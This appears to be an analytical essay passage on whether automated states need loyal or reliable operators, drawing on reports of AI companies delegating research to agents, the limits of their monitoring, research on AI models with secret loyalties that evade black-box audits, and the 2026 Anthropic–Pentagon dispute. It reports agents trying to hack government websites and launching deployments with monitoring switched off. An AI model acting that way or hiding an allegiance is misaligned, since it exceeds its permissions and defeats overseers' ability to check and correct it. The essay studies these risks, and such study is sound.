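Automation could push a ruler toward either the loyal candidate or the reliable one. The table starts from the earlier invented example, in which the reliable candidate had a 5 percent chance of defecting and a 1 percent chance of failing, the loyal candidate had a 1 percent chance of defecting and a 5 percent chance of failing, and losing power counted as a loss of 100 for the ruler.

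| Situation | Loyal candidate's chance of failing | Cost of a failure | Expected loss, reliable candidate | Expected loss, loyal candidate | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 5% | 150 | 6.5 | 8.5 | Reliable |
| Machines do the skilled work | 2% | 150 | 6.5 | 4.0 | Loyal |
| Machines do the skilled work, but one operator can wreck the system | 2% | 600 | 11.0 | 13.0 | Reliable |

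When machines supply competence, a ruler loses less by appointing loyalists, because even an untalented relative can leave the difficult work to the machines. But if that relative can also bring down the power grid with one wrong command, any faults the machines don't make up for become more dangerous.

With the lower failure rate, the ruler should switch back to the reliable candidate only if a failure would be more than four times as bad for him as losing power. That condition is hard to meet, since a ruler who loses power may also lose his freedom or his life, but a failure that started a nuclear war might meet it. If a failure would simply end his rule, the two outcomes are equally bad, and he should choose whoever is less likely to defect or fail. In this example that is the loyal candidate, whose combined risk is 3 percent, compared with 6 percent for the reliable candidate.

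This favors putting loyalty first, and so does the small number of posts. A ruler who needs 1,000 loyal officers has to rely on rough signs such as party membership, but one who needs only three operators may have known them all since childhood. He can also pay them extravagantly. If running the machines takes little skill, he gives up less talent by choosing only loyalists.

However, the argument depends on automation cutting the loyalist's chance of failing to 2 percent. Machines can make up for a lack of skill, but they help less with drinking, debt or a secret that invites blackmail. If those were the loyalist's main weaknesses, his chance of failing might stay at 5 percent. He would then be as risky as the reliable candidate whenever a failure would bring down the ruler.

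Coercion is a particularly good reason to put reliability first. A foreign government would have to corrupt many officers to control an ordinary army, but in an automated state it might need only one engineer. Even an engineer who loved the ruler could still give in if someone kidnapped his daughter. A ruler would also gain less from loyalty if no single operator could take control of the system or switch it off, because a defection would do less damage.

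A third arrangement is to demand loyalty at the top and reliability below, roughly as the Soviet Union did. Someone loyal, such as the ruler's brother, would authorize major actions, while sober and skilled technicians kept the machines running. This works only if the technicians can't change who can command the system. Anyone who installs updates would need to be both loyal and reliable, or the ruler would need a second person to check each update. As with two launch keys, the second person would make a rogue update less likely but could also block an update the ruler wanted.

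### What a constitutional government would want

A ruler seizing power wants operators to obey at least one plainly unlawful order. A constitutional government wants them to carry out lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, even when its own leaders give them. It therefore has reason to worry about how likely its operators are to obey an unlawful order.

Suppose a government wants a 95 percent chance that at least one operator will refuse an unlawful order. If the operators decide independently, each needs a 14 percent chance of refusing when there are 20 of them, and a 63 percent chance when there are three. A government that automates most of its work must find operators who are much more willing to refuse, or keep more operators than it needs to run the machines.

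Adding operators makes it more likely that one will refuse a lawful order by mistake. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a lawful order fails 3 percent of the time with three operators and 18 percent with 20. A government could reserve the larger group for orders that are especially dangerous or hard to reverse, and let fewer people approve routine ones. It should also choose people from different backgrounds and chains of command, since 20 officers who depend on the same superior for promotion may all give the same answer.

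Such a government would also have to screen for allegiance to the law. Three perfectly reliable operators might still carry out an unlawful order because they trusted whoever gave it.

Operators' allegiance to the state protects best against a ruler while courts and elections can still stop him from rewriting the law. Once he controls the legislature, he can legalize an order before giving it, and operators who had promised only to obey the law might then have no clear ground for refusing.

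### Whether machines already supply the competence

Companies that develop AI offer some of the best evidence on automation because they are automating their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, collects public figures on this change. The figures cover how much of their research the companies have given to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

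At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, AI wrote more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request, while people supervise it, correct it and approve the result.

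Machines therefore already supply much of the technical skill in at least one demanding field. People still set the direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon start to delegate these decisions too, because waiting for people slows the work. Anthropic reported that Claude spends around 80 percent of its working sessions waiting for someone to respond. A ruler competing with other states might feel similar pressure to remove the last operators.

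But skill does not make a system trustworthy. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no company can guarantee that its agents will pursue its developers' intended goals, and that some agents tried to hack government websites and other companies in 2026. Agents at OpenAI have also launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Even a brilliant officer with a comparable record would fail a reliability screen.

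Operators would therefore need to recognize when the system was doing something wrong. That takes expertise, and people at AI companies can check only a tiny part of what their agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, or at most about one in every million records overall. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers would need almost two years to read them at that pace, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

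Quick detection is not always enough. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. If the agent had been running a country's police force, it could have done a lot of harm in that time.

These findings weaken the case for untalented loyalists. The cousin who leaves the difficult work to the machine can't tell when to overrule it, so he may approve whatever it proposes. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing for this by planting flawed proposals among the decisions that people have to approve and counting how many they reject. American airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of fictitious weapons. A ruler could use such a test to check whether his loyalists were competent enough,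 and a constitutional government could include unlawful orders in it.

This evidence is limited because the companies chose which figures to publish and each uses its own measures. Apollo Research also tests monitoring systems for AI companies, so it has a professional interest in the problem. Writing software is very different from policing a city or collecting taxes, and progress in one may be weak evidence of progress in the others.

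### Loyalty inside the machine

If AI systems carry out most orders, a ruler also has to ask whom those systems serve. He could build a system that openly obeys him in everything, which would remove thousands of potential refusals at once, though other people could at least see what he had done. A system with a secret loyalty is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official purpose.

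*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, names a hostile state and an AI company executive among those who might benefit from such loyalties. Publicity and market pressure may restrain a loyalty that a company admits to, but a secret one is meant to escape them. The paper reports that researchers have built simple examples. It also mentions a model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior shows that a model can favor one person without its users knowing, though it does not by itself prove that anyone planted a loyalty.

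Secret loyalties in AI systems could threaten a dictator as well as a democracy. He might dismiss most of his army, rely on a system that appears loyal to him, and learn during a crisis that it serves the company that built it. The disloyalty would spread further than a single general's, because copies of the same model may all share it. Using one copy to check another would therefore offer little protection. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that automated monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they watch.

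The latest work on detecting hidden loyalties is only partly encouraging. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied small models that favored a particular politician in limited circumstances. Testing the models from the outside rarely exposed the loyalty, while checking the training data worked better. Auditors did somewhat better when they knew whom the model favored, but they still missed most cases. The models were much less capable than the leading ones, so hidden loyalties in an advanced system might be easier or harder to find.

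Auditors with access to a model's training data have an advantage over people who screen officers, because a developer can keep records of what it used to train the model, while no investigator can review everything an officer has learned. The records help only if they are complete and someone trustworthy checks them.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends four defenses: protecting the computers used to build the model, checking the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four seriously underdeveloped. They think a model that favors one side openly and consistently is fairly easy to find by asking it many political questions. They think a model that schemes for someone would be much harder to catch, although they judge that current models lack the abilities to do this. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda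 for Secret Loyalties*, researchers still need to find out how well existing defenses work and whether a secret loyalty can be removed once it is found.

### What the US government asked of an AI supplier

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic argued publicly about what a military AI system may refuse to do. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a model "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026).

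Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on constitutional, ethical and technical grounds. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply-chain risk and said that military contractors could not do any business with it. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that such labels usually go to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

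The government wanted a model available for "all lawful purposes", which was not, on its face, a demand for loyalty to the president. Such a model would resemble an officer who carries out every lawful order whatever she thinks of the policy. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, objected to a company having "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". His point has some force, because voters did not choose Anthropic and cannot remove its managers. A supplier that can rule out lawful operations has a veto that the law does not give to any officer.

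However, "all lawful purposes" leaves open who decides what is lawful. An officer ordered to spy on the opposition can recognize that the order may be illegal and refuse. If the government's own lawyers make that judgment and the model follows it, only the lawyers or the few people operating the system can refuse. The administration had already dismissed the top lawyers of three services in 2025. Limits inside the model could replace some of the lost refusals, but a private company would then choose those limits.

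Politics also appears to have affected the dispute. Trump called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs" when he announced the ban. On the same day, OpenAI said that the Defense Department had agreed to use its technology, supposedly under the same two restrictions. If the restrictions were the same, the government objected less to the limits than to the company that insisted on them. Reason doubted that they were the same, though, and described OpenAI's contract as allowing all lawful use.

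Courts have differed over the government's response. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic with a much wider ban (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the label, although one judge dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

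Lin's distinction resembles the difference between keeping Major Hering off a missile crew and ending his career. A supplier that expects to lose one contract over a refusal may still insist on its limits. If it expects to lose most of its other business too, it may drop those limits, and its competitors may drop theirs before anyone asks.

### Screening the people who build the systems

Governments that rely on AI also have to trust the people who build it. Banerjee and Aarne divide dangerous insiders into foreign recruits, people with ideological motives and people with personal grievances. Feroz Khan listed very similar motives for insiders in Pakistan's nuclear program. Banerjee and Aarne want AI companies to run insider-threat programs, restrict access to important systems and keep logs that nobody can alter.

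*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommended that companies set levels of access to their most advanced internal systems according to need, and potentially require security clearances. This proposal is not evidence of what companies require of their staff.

Clearances would subject AI companies' staff to government checks on both reliability and loyalty and, with limited exceptions, exclude researchers who are not citizens. The government would gain considerable power over who may work on advanced AI. An administration that wanted its own supporters in these jobs could interpret "loyalty" more strictly without changing the rule, as a commander could in the nuclear program.

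Companies would also have to decide how to screen their own leaders. A junior engineer may have direct access to a model's training, but an executive can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore think executives deserve particular scrutiny, especially if AI advances too quickly for companies to adapt their rules. A program that screened every engineer but not the chief executive would have the same gap as the American clearance order, which exempts the president. Voters can at least remove a president, but a chief executive usually answers to a board whose members may understand the system less well.
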